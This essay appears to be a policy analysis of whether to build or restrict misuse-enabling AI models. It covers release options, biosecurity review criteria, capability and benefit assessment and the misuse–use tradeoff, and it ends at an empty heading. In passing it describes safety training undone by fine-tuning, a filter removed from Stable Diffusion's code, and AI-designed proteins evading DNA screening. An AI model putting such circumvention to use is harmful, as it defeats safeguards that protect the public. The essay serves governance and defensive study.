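# When not to build an AI model, and how to restrict one to trusted parties

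## The decisions to build a model, to release it and to grant access

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data to do a task, such as writing software or predicting the structure of a protein. Some models, called misuse-enabling models, would make it materially easier to cause serious deliberate harm, for instance by designing a dangerous pathogen or breaking into critical computer systems. Their developers, and the funders and governments with power over them, have to decide whether such a model should exist and, if so, who may have it.

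The strictest published rule comes from biosecurity, the field that works to prevent the deliberate or accidental spread of disease. Under the rule in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, June 2026), a review before training may recommend, as a last resort, that nobody develop the model. It may do so only if the model would greatly enable misuse, the model would bring few benefits, and no safeguard (any measure that lowers the risk of misuse) would be adequate.

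Such judgements are hard because models can be dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Hanke and colleagues warn that a model that designs antibodies against influenza for use as medicine could also help someone make a virus better at attaching to its host's cells. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) that a system that finds software flaws helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. Someone can also modify a system designed only for good ends to serve bad ones, as Shevlane describes in *Structured Access* (2022). Because of dual use, restrictions may reduce legitimate use by more than they reduce misuse. Anderljung and Hazell defend them only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted way of restricting exists.

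### Four decisions

The decision whether to train a model comes first, and it is the only one that can keep a dangerous ability from coming into existence. But one developer's refusal does not bind the next, so who may train the model is a separate decision. A government might accept that a model should exist but want only certain institutions to build it or hold the data it needs, an arrangement called restricted development. Governments can restrict development by controlling the inputs to training, which Anderljung and Hazell list as computing power, data, algorithmic insight and talent. In October 2022 the United States restricted the first of these by imposing wide-ranging controls on the export of AI chips to China.

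Release means making the finished model accessible to people outside the organisation that trained it. A developer can decline to release a model and still use it internally. A developer that does release it must decide who may use it, and may not be able to decide this alone. In June 2026 OpenAI wanted to release its new model GPT-5.6 Sol, but limited it to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said that it should not become the long-term default.

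Each decision limits the later ones. For example, once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download, it is too late to decide who should be allowed to use it.

### Training, weights and what the developer keeps hold of

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Developers train a model by showing it examples, often billions or trillions of them, and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest stage of training a general-purpose model (one trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task) takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.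 Developers use a second stage to refine the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model.

A developer can let people use a model without giving them that file by offering access through an application programming interface (API). The user's software sends a request over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. With open weights, the developer publishes the file and users run the model on their own machines. Shevlane explains the difference by treating a model as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

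A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can require users to log in, block certain requests, limit the number of requests, watch for abuse, cut off offenders and change the rules later. When OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 this way, it treated some uses as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

Open weights remove nearly all of this. The developer cannot see who is running the model or why, and cannot recall it. Safety training remains in the released weights, but a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Safeguards outside the weights are weaker still. Anderljung and Hazell recount that users of early versions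 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. The developer cannot repair the damage afterwards either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing obliges users to install a corrected version and that malicious users have every reason not to.

In practice, the contrast between open weights and API access is less sharp. Running and modifying the largest models takes computing power and skill that most people lack, so Tse and colleagues expect the direct danger from open weights at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, one such group can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else. Some APIs let customers train the model further, which can override its safety behaviour, and a patient user can collect a model's answers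 and train an imitation on them. But the developer can still notice misuse of the API and respond.

Restricting access also preserves the developer's power, which critics object to. Open weights let outside researchers check a company's claims, allow hospitals or firms to keep sensitive data on their own premises, and spread control of the technology beyond a few companies. On the last point, Shevlane replies that open release lets each user do as they like with the model but gives nobody a say over what others do with it, and that if the worry is unaccountable companies, governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This seems right about control, but it does less for the researchers, some of whom need to examine the weights themselves. Shevlane could offer them only proposals for letting outsiders run such tests without being given the weights.

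Some developers known for openness have begun to judge the release of a model's weights separately from access through a website or API. Inc. Russia reported that under a new policy, the Chinese company DeepSeek will publish the weights of a model that matches the leading closed systems in a dangerous field only if the model shows a sufficient safety margin. If DeepSeek withholds the weights, it may still offer the model through its website and API.

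The practice of weighing misuse before work begins comes from the wet lab, where safety committees and funders came to review risky experiments in advance. AI developers first weighed misuse when deciding what to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model in four sizes, and released only the smallest, citing fears of fake news and automated abuse. It released the largest nine months later, after finding what *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls minimal evidence of misuse. Shevlane, who coined the term "structured access", does not count GPT-2 as a case of it, because the smaller versions were worse at everything and OpenAI kept no control over the copies it gave out. GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API, is the early example.

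The GPT-2 evidence calls for some caution. OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by watching public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Students had also replicated the model before the final release, so by then withholding it could do little more than cause a delay.

### The options in order of strictness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully open to fully closed. The scale covers only models that have already been built. Adding the decisions about training extends it to include not building a model at all.

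| Option | What people outside get | What control remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open release | Weights, training code and training data | None over copies already downloaded |
| Open weights | Weights only | None over copies; outsiders find it harder to rebuild the model from scratch |
| Gated download | Weights, for approved users | Choice of recipients, but no view of what they do or whether they pass the file on |
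| General API access | Use of the model, for anyone who signs up | Filtering, monitoring, limits and withdrawal of access |
| API access for vetted users | Use of the model, after a check of identity and purpose | The same, plus the power to turn applicants away |
| No release | Nothing | Internal use only, with the weights under guard |
| Restricted development | Nothing, unless an approved institution grants access | Only approved institutions train the model or use the data it needs |
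| Not building | Nothing | No model to control |

Gated download and API access for vetted users are forms of restricted release that differ considerably in strength. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share files within their circles, though it still poses some barrier. In a managed access system, checks on users grow stricter as a model's risk rises.

Staged release has no row because it is a way of moving through the table over time. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A leak can cut a staged release short. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion through its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked within twelve days. Any model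 that exists could leak, including one that its developer never meant to release, which is one reason to take the bottom two rows seriously.

A developer can also change what it builds. Evo 2's developers left some viral data out of the genetic sequences they trained the model on. This made it worse at tasks relevant to misuse but preserved its overall function. Outsiders can restore some of that ability by training the model further on the missing data, so the choice of how to release it still matters.

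### Models built for one ability and models built for many

Deciding well whether to train a model depends on what can be known about it beforehand. Biological AI models, which learn mainly from data such as genetic or protein sequences, often have a stated purpose. For example, researchers built EVEScape to predict which mutations would let a virus evade the immune system. A reviewer can tell from the proposal alone that this is a capability of concern, meaning a specific ability that could contribute to large-scale harm. Although such a project might fail, Hanke and colleagues argue that developers should assume it will succeed, as laboratory researchers already must when they anticipate the outcome of a risky experiment.

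The plan for a general-purpose model reveals much less. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, which it opened only to selected partners in 2026, on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Nearly every developer wants those abilities, so a rule against training them would be a rule against general-purpose models.

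Still, developers can foresee an ability they didn't intend to create. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested models for cyber skills since 2023, found that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, where evaluators directed it to attack and gave it network access. After a rise like that, anyone who trains a stronger coding model has good reason to expect it to be better at hacking too, even if they can't know how much better until it is tested.

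The distinction between the two kinds of model is also unclear for some biological models. These are broad foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks, and Hanke and colleagues accept that these models' dangerous abilities are harder to foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further and classes Evo 2 and the structure predictor AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI because of that adaptability.

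For general-purpose models, most of the effort has gone into testing the finished product and adding safeguards before release. Hanke and colleagues want the effort for the riskier biological models to come before training, partly for practical reasons. Most developers of biological models are academics, with little capacity for safeguards and under pressure to publish quickly. An analysis they cite of more than 1,100 such models found safeguards against misuse in fewer than 1.5% of them. Developers also often release these models with open weights, and when they plan to do so, deciding to train a model is nearly the same as deciding to give it to everyone.

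## What makes a model highly misuse-enabling

Reviewers may recommend against building a model only if it would be "highly misuse-enabling", but Hanke and colleagues do not set a score for that phrase. They list what reviewers should weigh and leave future expert groups to set the numbers. The phrase seems to cover models at the top of their risk scale. Such a model would probably have one or more severe capabilities of concern, work on many dangerous pathogens, do more than tools already available, and be easy for outsiders to obtain or adapt.

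This bar is much higher than the bar for reviewing a model. A review begins when developers can reasonably expect a model to have even one capability of concern, or when they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of biological models to meet either test, and meeting one is a reason to examine a model more closely rather than to reject it.

### What reviewers weigh

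A model's risk score should rise with the number, severity and breadth of the capabilities of concern it would have. Breadth matters because a model that can predict dangerous changes in many families of virus opens more routes to harm than one that works on a single virus. Reviewers then estimate how likely the model is to have these capabilities. A reasonable expectation is enough to start a review, but reviewers should give more weight to capabilities the model is almost certain to have than to unlikely ones.

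Hanke and colleagues also ask whether the model would exceed what existing, openly available models can do. This is its marginal uplift, the help it gives a wrongdoer beyond what existing tools give. They do not say how to combine this with the other factors. If each factor simply added points, a model with five capabilities of concern, all matched by free tools, would score as highly misuse-enabling while giving a wrongdoer almost nothing new. It seems better to count the other factors only when the model gives some marginal uplift.

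Measuring how much a model enables misuse requires a baseline, and researchers choose different ones. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, mention internet search engines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used internet access as the baseline for a model not yet released. In it, 527 red teams played the part of attackers in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear fields in which they were not experts. Hanke and colleagues compare a proposed model with other models. This is a harder baseline to beat, because a new model might be far more useful than a search engine but no more useful than a model already free to download. Every open release raises this baseline, so a proposal that looks highly misuse-enabling one year may look ordinary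 the next. If the developer would train the model on data that nobody else has, existing models are less likely to have the same ability, and the risk score should go up.

Marginal uplift also depends on who the user is. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, someone acting alone mainly gains information and troubleshooting help but still lacks laboratory skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. A state programme gains least relative to what it can already do, but a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms because the programme has specialists, private data and good laboratories. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)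 avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

A capable tool causes deliberate harm only if someone tries to misuse it and succeeds. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates risk using six parameters, including the number of people with the resources and intent, their chances of technical and operational success, the likelihood of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. A reviewer who looks only at capability covers only some of these parameters.

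The remaining factors concern what happens after training. Reviewers should ask how easily someone could give the model a dangerous ability later, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of new data). Hanke and colleagues add that keeping the weights closed doesn't fully solve this, because if the training data and code are public, someone could retrain the model from scratch, perhaps with help from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Reviewers should also raise the score the more openly the developer plans to release the model.

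Intended openness is a slightly odd fit for this list, because the developer can change it. If a model scores high mostly because its developer plans to publish the weights, that is a reason to change the plan. It is weaker evidence that the model is too dangerous to exist. To judge that, a reviewer would do better to score the model as if its developer kept it under tight control.

### Which capabilities count

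Pannu and colleagues based their list of capabilities on a May 2024 United States policy on risky laboratory research. The policy sorts experiments into two categories by their possible outcomes, and the researchers matched each outcome with things an AI model might do to bring it about.

Category 1 has nine outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, creating a new toxin, widening the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, and helping it to escape detection, treatment or existing immunity. Category 2 has four, all tied to human pandemics: making a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily between people, making it more virulent in people, helping it to evade human immunity, and creating or reconstructing such a pathogen, including one that has been eradicated. Some traits appear in both categories, and a capability falls under Category 2 when it raises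 the prospect of a pandemic.

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test for Category 2 first. Their main argument is that a transmissible pathogen keeps spreading after its release, whereas a toxin or a non-transmissible disease can kill many people but is self-limiting. They also argue that restrictions should be few and well aimed, because nobody can test a model for every possible biological misuse and attempts to restrict scientific information run into practical and legal trouble. They admit that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which focuses more on common accidents with smaller consequences.

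Some alarming abilities rank lower under this ordering. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took a drug-discovery model, reversed its objective so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. This Category 1 capability would still trigger a review, but it would weigh less than an ability to make a pandemic virus more transmissible.

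The list names capabilities rather than pathogens. Biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous construct may not match anything on a list of pathogens, and a regulator who relies on such a list may stop looking for new threats. Pathogen lists are easier to follow, however, and Pannu and colleagues still see a use for them in law enforcement and export controls.

Much of the list described things AI might do in future. In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues counted only one of their examples, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity, as fully realised and scientifically validated. Researchers have since used the genomic models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. Others used protein-design tools to disguise hazardous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening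 software missed them, although Hanke and colleagues note that developers could patch the software and that the disguised proteins did not work well enough when tested. According to Chan and colleagues, as of September 2026 no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation that it worked.

### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic attempt to score biological tools is the Global Risk Index, by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. They then found 1,131 tools from 76 countries by searching the literature, asking experts and running targeted searches (Chan and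 colleagues give the total as 1,107). They chose 57 for full assessment from the 367 with potentially frontier capabilities.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities, from "very low" to "critical", and on their maturity and availability, then combined the scores into one rating. It rated 13 tools Red, the band of highest concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The assessors had selected the most advanced tools, so the 23% rated Red is a poor guide to biological AI in general.

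The dangerous tools were easy to get. Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and that 82.5% of all 57 tools had at least one open component. The figure for Red tools needs some care because assessors also scored availability, which presumably made open tools more likely to land in the top band. The team also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, which is better evidence that developers as a group were not holding back the more dangerous tools.

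The Index has two limits as a guide to whether to build something. First, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience designed the scoring for finished tools. They recommend that developers and funders apply it before funding or building a tool, but Hanke and colleagues say that nobody has yet explored how well this works. Second, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the team did not disclose which tools they scored. This avoids giving would-be attackers a list of dangerous tools, but outsiders cannot check the scores or use the Red tools as worked examples. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the assessments current, with public summaries, fuller data for trusted governments and a calculator that lets developers estimate their own model's risk.

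### Judging a model before it exists

EVEScape, the model built to predict immune escape, is the easy case to judge. Experts have ranked that ability among the most concerning capabilities of biological models, and it bears directly on Category 2 when the virus could cause a pandemic. A reviewer who assumed its developers would succeed would have been right. Walsh and Gronvall (2025) report in *Virologist Opinions* that the tool predicts escape mutants of SARS-CoV-2 as accurately as some laboratory methods.

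Having this capability does not necessarily make EVEScape *highly* misuse-enabling. Chan and colleagues stress that predicting a property, optimising an existing sequence, generating a genome and constructing a living organism are separate achievements, and that a dangerous pathogen needs several traits at once. A virus that evades immunity but no longer spreads well would make a poor weapon. EVEScape would shorten one part of a long process, so the reviewer would have to ask how much work remains and whether other tools already do what EVEScape does.

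It is hard to judge how much a broad biological foundation model would enable misuse, because a proposal for one doesn't name a capability of concern. Evo 2, for example, learned from about nine trillion base pairs of DNA (the paired units that make up the molecule) drawn from all domains of life. The bacteriophage genomes illustrate the difficulty, since users designed a working virus with a general tool after it had been built.

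Reviewers can instead assess the model's training data, which takes less guesswork than predicting its future abilities. Hanke and colleagues make sensitive training data a trigger in its own right, using a proposed five-tier scale called Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence that data shapes dangerous abilities. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes plants, animals and people), did poorly at predicting how mutations affect the fitness of human viruses.

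Putting such data back has the opposite effect. Researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, then tested it on other human viruses that were not in its training data. The fine-tuned version predicted those sequences better than the original did, which suggests that it had learned something general about human viruses and had not just memorised the 110. It was also better at identifying variants of SARS-CoV-2 that escape immunity, though Chan and colleagues call this ability modest. A reviewer therefore has reason to expect a broad model trained on human viruses to be more dangerous than one trained without them, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

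Bloomfield and colleagues describe their tiers as hypotheses that need testing. They assume that the riskiest data is functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a sequence does, such as how tightly a viral protein binds to human cells. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If large models can predict function from enough ordinary sequence data, a reviewer who relies on the tiers will underestimate the risk those models pose.

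A biological model may also become more dangerous if AI agents can operate it for people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects scientists to send their questions to AI agents that then use a range of specialised biological tools. This would let people with less training use a tool that now requires an expert. Its developer could therefore be wrong about who can use it, even if the tool matches the proposal exactly.

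### General-purpose models with cyber skills

The factors were written for biology, but most also apply to a general-purpose model that can break into computer systems. Claude Mythos Preview would score high on severity, since SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes it as able to find and exploit weaknesses in software that power grids, financial networks and hospitals depend on. Its skills also apply to many kinds of target. There are fewer barriers to causing damage than in biology, because a cyber-capable model can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and act directly inside digital systems, whereas someone with a pathogen design still has to obtain materials and make the pathogen in a laboratory.

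The definition doesn't help a developer estimate how likely a future model is to meet it. A developer may expect its next general-purpose model to be better at hacking, but that improvement alone doesn't make the model highly misuse-enabling. SecureBio similarly notes that experts had warned for years that models were passing the relevant milestones, yet it was hard to predict exactly when one would become dangerous in practice. SecureBio thinks the hacking threshold was at least better defined than the one in biology, where it expects dangerous uplift to emerge along a spectrum with no clear line.

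For these models, developers can apply the definition mainly once the model is finished. They can still decide in advance what test result would be too dangerous and how they would respond. OpenAI, for example, defines levels of risk up to "Critical" and checks its models against them. Hanke and colleagues recommend similar "if-then" commitments for biological models whose abilities are uncertain. However, a commitment that takes effect after testing can only limit what happens to the model afterward, unless the developer tests repeatedly during training and is willing to stop.

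Evaluators also need to measure a model's capabilities separately from its refusals. SecureBio combines several biological tests into a single index, on which some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers trained them to refuse risky tasks. These scores measure the models with their safeguards on. To judge whether a model is misuse-enabling, evaluators need to test it with the refusals removed, particularly if someone could later remove them.

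### Whether reviewers can agree on what to expect

Critics object that "reasonably anticipated" means different things to different people, and Hanke and colleagues accept this. Experts already disagree when they apply the phrase to laboratory experiments, and with AI they must also guess at the abilities of a model that has not been built yet.

Walsh and Gronvall heard a stronger version of the objection when they interviewed American scientists, nearly all of them academic virologists, between May and July 2024. Virologists can reason from known biology when they predict the result of an experiment. Many AI models work in ways nobody fully understands, so the interviewees doubted that anyone could predict their behaviour in the same way. They also complained that some terms are vague. "Novel pathogen", for example, could mean a slight variant of a known virus or something with an entirely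 new function.

Hanke and colleagues respond by proposing standard criteria with worked examples, training for reviewers, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymised registry of decisions that would show where reviewers diverge. These measures should make decisions more consistent, but they cannot ensure the decisions are correct, because reviewers with the same training can make the same mistake. The black-box objection is weaker for a model like EVEScape, because a reviewer can know what its developers are trying to make it do without understanding how it will work internally. The objection is more serious for a broad foundation model, where the training data is probably a better guide than the developers' aims.

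### Whether potential overstates the danger

Walsh and Gronvall also warn that judging a model by its theoretical potential may overestimate both the likelihood and the harm of misuse. Most of their interviewees wanted laboratory evidence before they would believe a model could design a new pathogen, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough. Some asked why AI should be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous when scientists cannot routinely do it themselves. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called the research on the subject immature and often speculative, and found no sign of an immediate risk from the models of the time.

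As the virologists themselves noted, laboratory proof would require someone to make the suspected pathogen to test the model, at considerable risk and for little benefit. Researchers can use harmless stand-ins, but these give only indirect evidence. Before training, there is no model to test, so a rule that required proof would never stop a model from being built. Anyone who accepts that some models should not exist therefore has to act on weaker evidence. The virologists' views are also limited as evidence, because the analysis used only 20 interviews, most of the interviewees did not routinely use AI in their research, and the interviews are now more than two years old.

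*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for the sceptics. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials and no human guidance.

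The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Written tests would have suggested that the models would help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%.

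However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these users and these models.

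The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that researchers overstate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is, and a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That study used computer-based tasks, so its result is compatible with the trial's. Language models may help a lot with planning and analysis but much less at the laboratory bench. Automation could narrow that gap. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote scripts that correctly directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. But a real attacker would also have to acquire materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

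Reviewers can learn less from the trial about models like EVEScape. It measured how much a chatbot helps a beginner, but the concern with a specialised biological model is how much it helps someone who can already work in a laboratory. Pannu and colleagues observed in 2025 that none of the small studies published by then had measured how much foundation models trained on biological data add to the risk. Reviewers therefore have to infer such a model's marginal uplift from its purpose, its training data and the performance of existing tools.

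## How the benefits of a proposed model are weighed

A model that greatly enables misuse may still be worth building, so reviewers must also judge whether it would bring "few benefits". Hanke and colleagues do not define that phrase. They treat biological models as beneficial by default and ask about benefits only when a model's risks have triggered a review. Reviewers then have little guidance, because life scientists have few clear criteria for assessing the benefits of research and none made for biological AI models.

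The rule makes most sense if reviewers count only what a model would add. On that reading, a model has few benefits if, even when it works as planned, it would achieve little more than existing or safer methods could in about the same time. Such a model could still be useful, even popular.

### Scoring the benefits

Hanke and colleagues suggest adapting a tool for laboratory research, RAND's *Evaluating Safety and Security in Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers who use it score a project on several possible benefits, including improvements to existing medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other defences against disease), new targets for treatments or vaccines, better diagnostics, early warning or predictive modelling, and pathogen monitoring. For each benefit, they can consider what products the work should bring to market, how soon it would have an effect, how close the technology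 is to practical use, and how much it would improve on existing methods.

EVEScape predicts which mutations let a virus evade immunity. Its most obvious benefits are early warning of dangerous variants and vaccines designed with them in mind. A reviewer would ask how soon health agencies or vaccine makers could use its predictions, and how much better the predictions are than laboratory tests. Since EVEScape is about as accurate as some of those tests, most of the improvement would have to come from speed or cost.

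Hanke and colleagues expect that reviewers could save work by reusing some findings for similar models. They would still have to assess how much each new model improves on existing methods, because a second model of the same kind usually adds less than the first. The factors Hanke and colleagues name all concern health, so reviewers would need other factors for a model meant to improve crops.

Hanke and colleagues also want developers to show a clear near-term application in public health. Developers should name the main way the model would bring its benefit, say when, and state what else would have to go right. For example, a model that finds vaccine targets helps nobody until a manufacturer develops a vaccine, tests it and gets it to patients. Promising only to "improve pandemic preparedness" is not enough.

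### Safer routes to the same benefit

A risky model is hard to justify, however useful it is, if a safer method would do the same job. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, citing 2022 World Health Organization guidance, says researchers have an obligation to choose less risky research when it would be equally beneficial. According to *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (Greene and Casagrande, 2022), Lipsitch and Galvani similarly argued in 2014 that scientists should experiment with new potential pandemic pathogens only if safer methods could not provide the expected public health benefits. They also listed methods they considered less risky and more likely to produce usable results.

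Greene and Casagrande point out that if one option is clearly both safer and more beneficial, reviewers don't have to estimate the exact benefit of either. But such an option does not always exist, and experts may disagree about whether it does. If the safer method provides only part of the benefit, reviewers have to estimate how much the risky model would add.

A model is sometimes safer than the experiment it replaces. To learn which hosts a virus can infect or what its mutations do, researchers used to infect animals or pass the virus repeatedly from one animal to another. Hanke and colleagues report that models can increasingly predict the answers. Replacing such an experiment removes the chance of a laboratory accident, and reviewers should count that as a benefit. However, the model may increase the risk of deliberate misuse, because it is much easier to copy than a high-security laboratory.

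### The misuse–use tradeoff

Restrictions that prevent misuse usually prevent some legitimate use as well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse–use tradeoff and assess it with two ratios, which apply to any kind of AI model. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. Each total is the number of cases multiplied by the average harm or value of a case. The targetedness ratio measures how much more a restriction affects misuse than use. It depends on how well the restriction picks out misuses, and on how far it reduces the harm or value of the cases it affects. (Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of this ratio is upside down compared with their equation, but only the equation gives a sensible result.) Multiplying the two ratios gives:

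harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio

If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefit, leaving aside the expense of running it.

Suppose misuse of a model would do half as much harm as legitimate use does good, so the value ratio is 0.5. A restriction that prevents 80% of the harm but loses 10% of the good has a targetedness ratio of 8. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, so the restriction prevents four times as much harm as the good it loses. Not building the model removes all of the harm and all of the good, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.5. That product exceeds 1, the threshold for justifying a decision not to build, only if misuse would do more harm than legitimate use does good. Even then, a restriction may be better. If misuse did twice as much harm as legitimate use did good, the model would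 still have a net benefit under the same restriction, so restricting it would be better than not building it.

Anderljung and Hazell's first condition for restricting a capability is that other measures are not enough. They generally prefer to limit the damage from misuse or punish the people responsible, because by then the authorities know more about what someone has done. Nuclear weapons are an exception, and governments try to stop them from spreading because defence against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation.

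Their second condition, that the harm be large, covers two situations. If misuse does more harm than use does good, they would prefer the capability not to exist. Their example is DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs. If legitimate use does more good but the possible harm is very severe, they favour spending more on a well-targeted restriction, which also meets their third condition, that the restriction have little effect on legitimate use. For a drug-discovery model that could design toxins, they suggest that the developer offer access only through an API, block any compound above a set level of toxicity, and let researchers working on defences against toxins apply for approval.

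Most general-purpose models probably belong with the drug-discovery model. They have so many legitimate uses that "few benefits" would rarely describe them.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a proposed model would yield 10 units of benefit a year. It would also raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000,000 units of harm by 1 in 10,000, compared with the risk from existing tools alone. Multiplying the added chance by the harm gives an expected harm of 100 units a year, ten times the benefit, so the model fails this test. If safeguards remove 95% of the added risk, the expected harm falls to 5 units a year, half the benefit, and the model passes.

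Now suppose a safer method already yields 8 of the 10 units of benefit. The model adds only 2 units, which is less than the remaining 5 units of expected harm, so it fails the comparison despite the same safeguards.

These verdicts depend heavily on the estimated probability. The table shows what happens if the true chance is ten times higher or lower.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe before safeguards | Expected harm after safeguards | Model adds 10 units of benefit | Model adds 2 units of benefit |
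|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | Passes | Passes |

Much smaller errors can also matter. The model that adds 10 units breaks even at a chance of 1 in 5,000, only twice the original estimate. Its expected harm would also exceed its benefit if the safeguards removed 85% of the risk instead of 95%.

A tenfold error is quite plausible. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* explains that reviewers of dual-use research have to judge the chance that unspecified people will use some findings to develop an unspecified destructive capability at an unspecified time. Expressing benefit and harm in the same units is also a simplification. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Risk-Benefit Assessment* warns researchers that the two are not always easy to quantify in comparable ways, and Duke University's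 *Risk/Benefit Analysis of Research Project* accepts that some of the researchers' answers may be speculative.

Reviewers could allow for error by requiring benefits to exceed expected harm by a set margin. According to Hanke and colleagues, the public funder UK Research and Innovation encourages researchers to seek independent advice to ensure that anticipated benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". If reviewers took "significantly" to mean at least tenfold, they would reject the model with 10 units of benefit and 5 of expected harm. The benefits of any model they approved would still at least equal the expected harm if the risk turned out to be ten times higher than they thought.

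### Balancing and fixed ceilings

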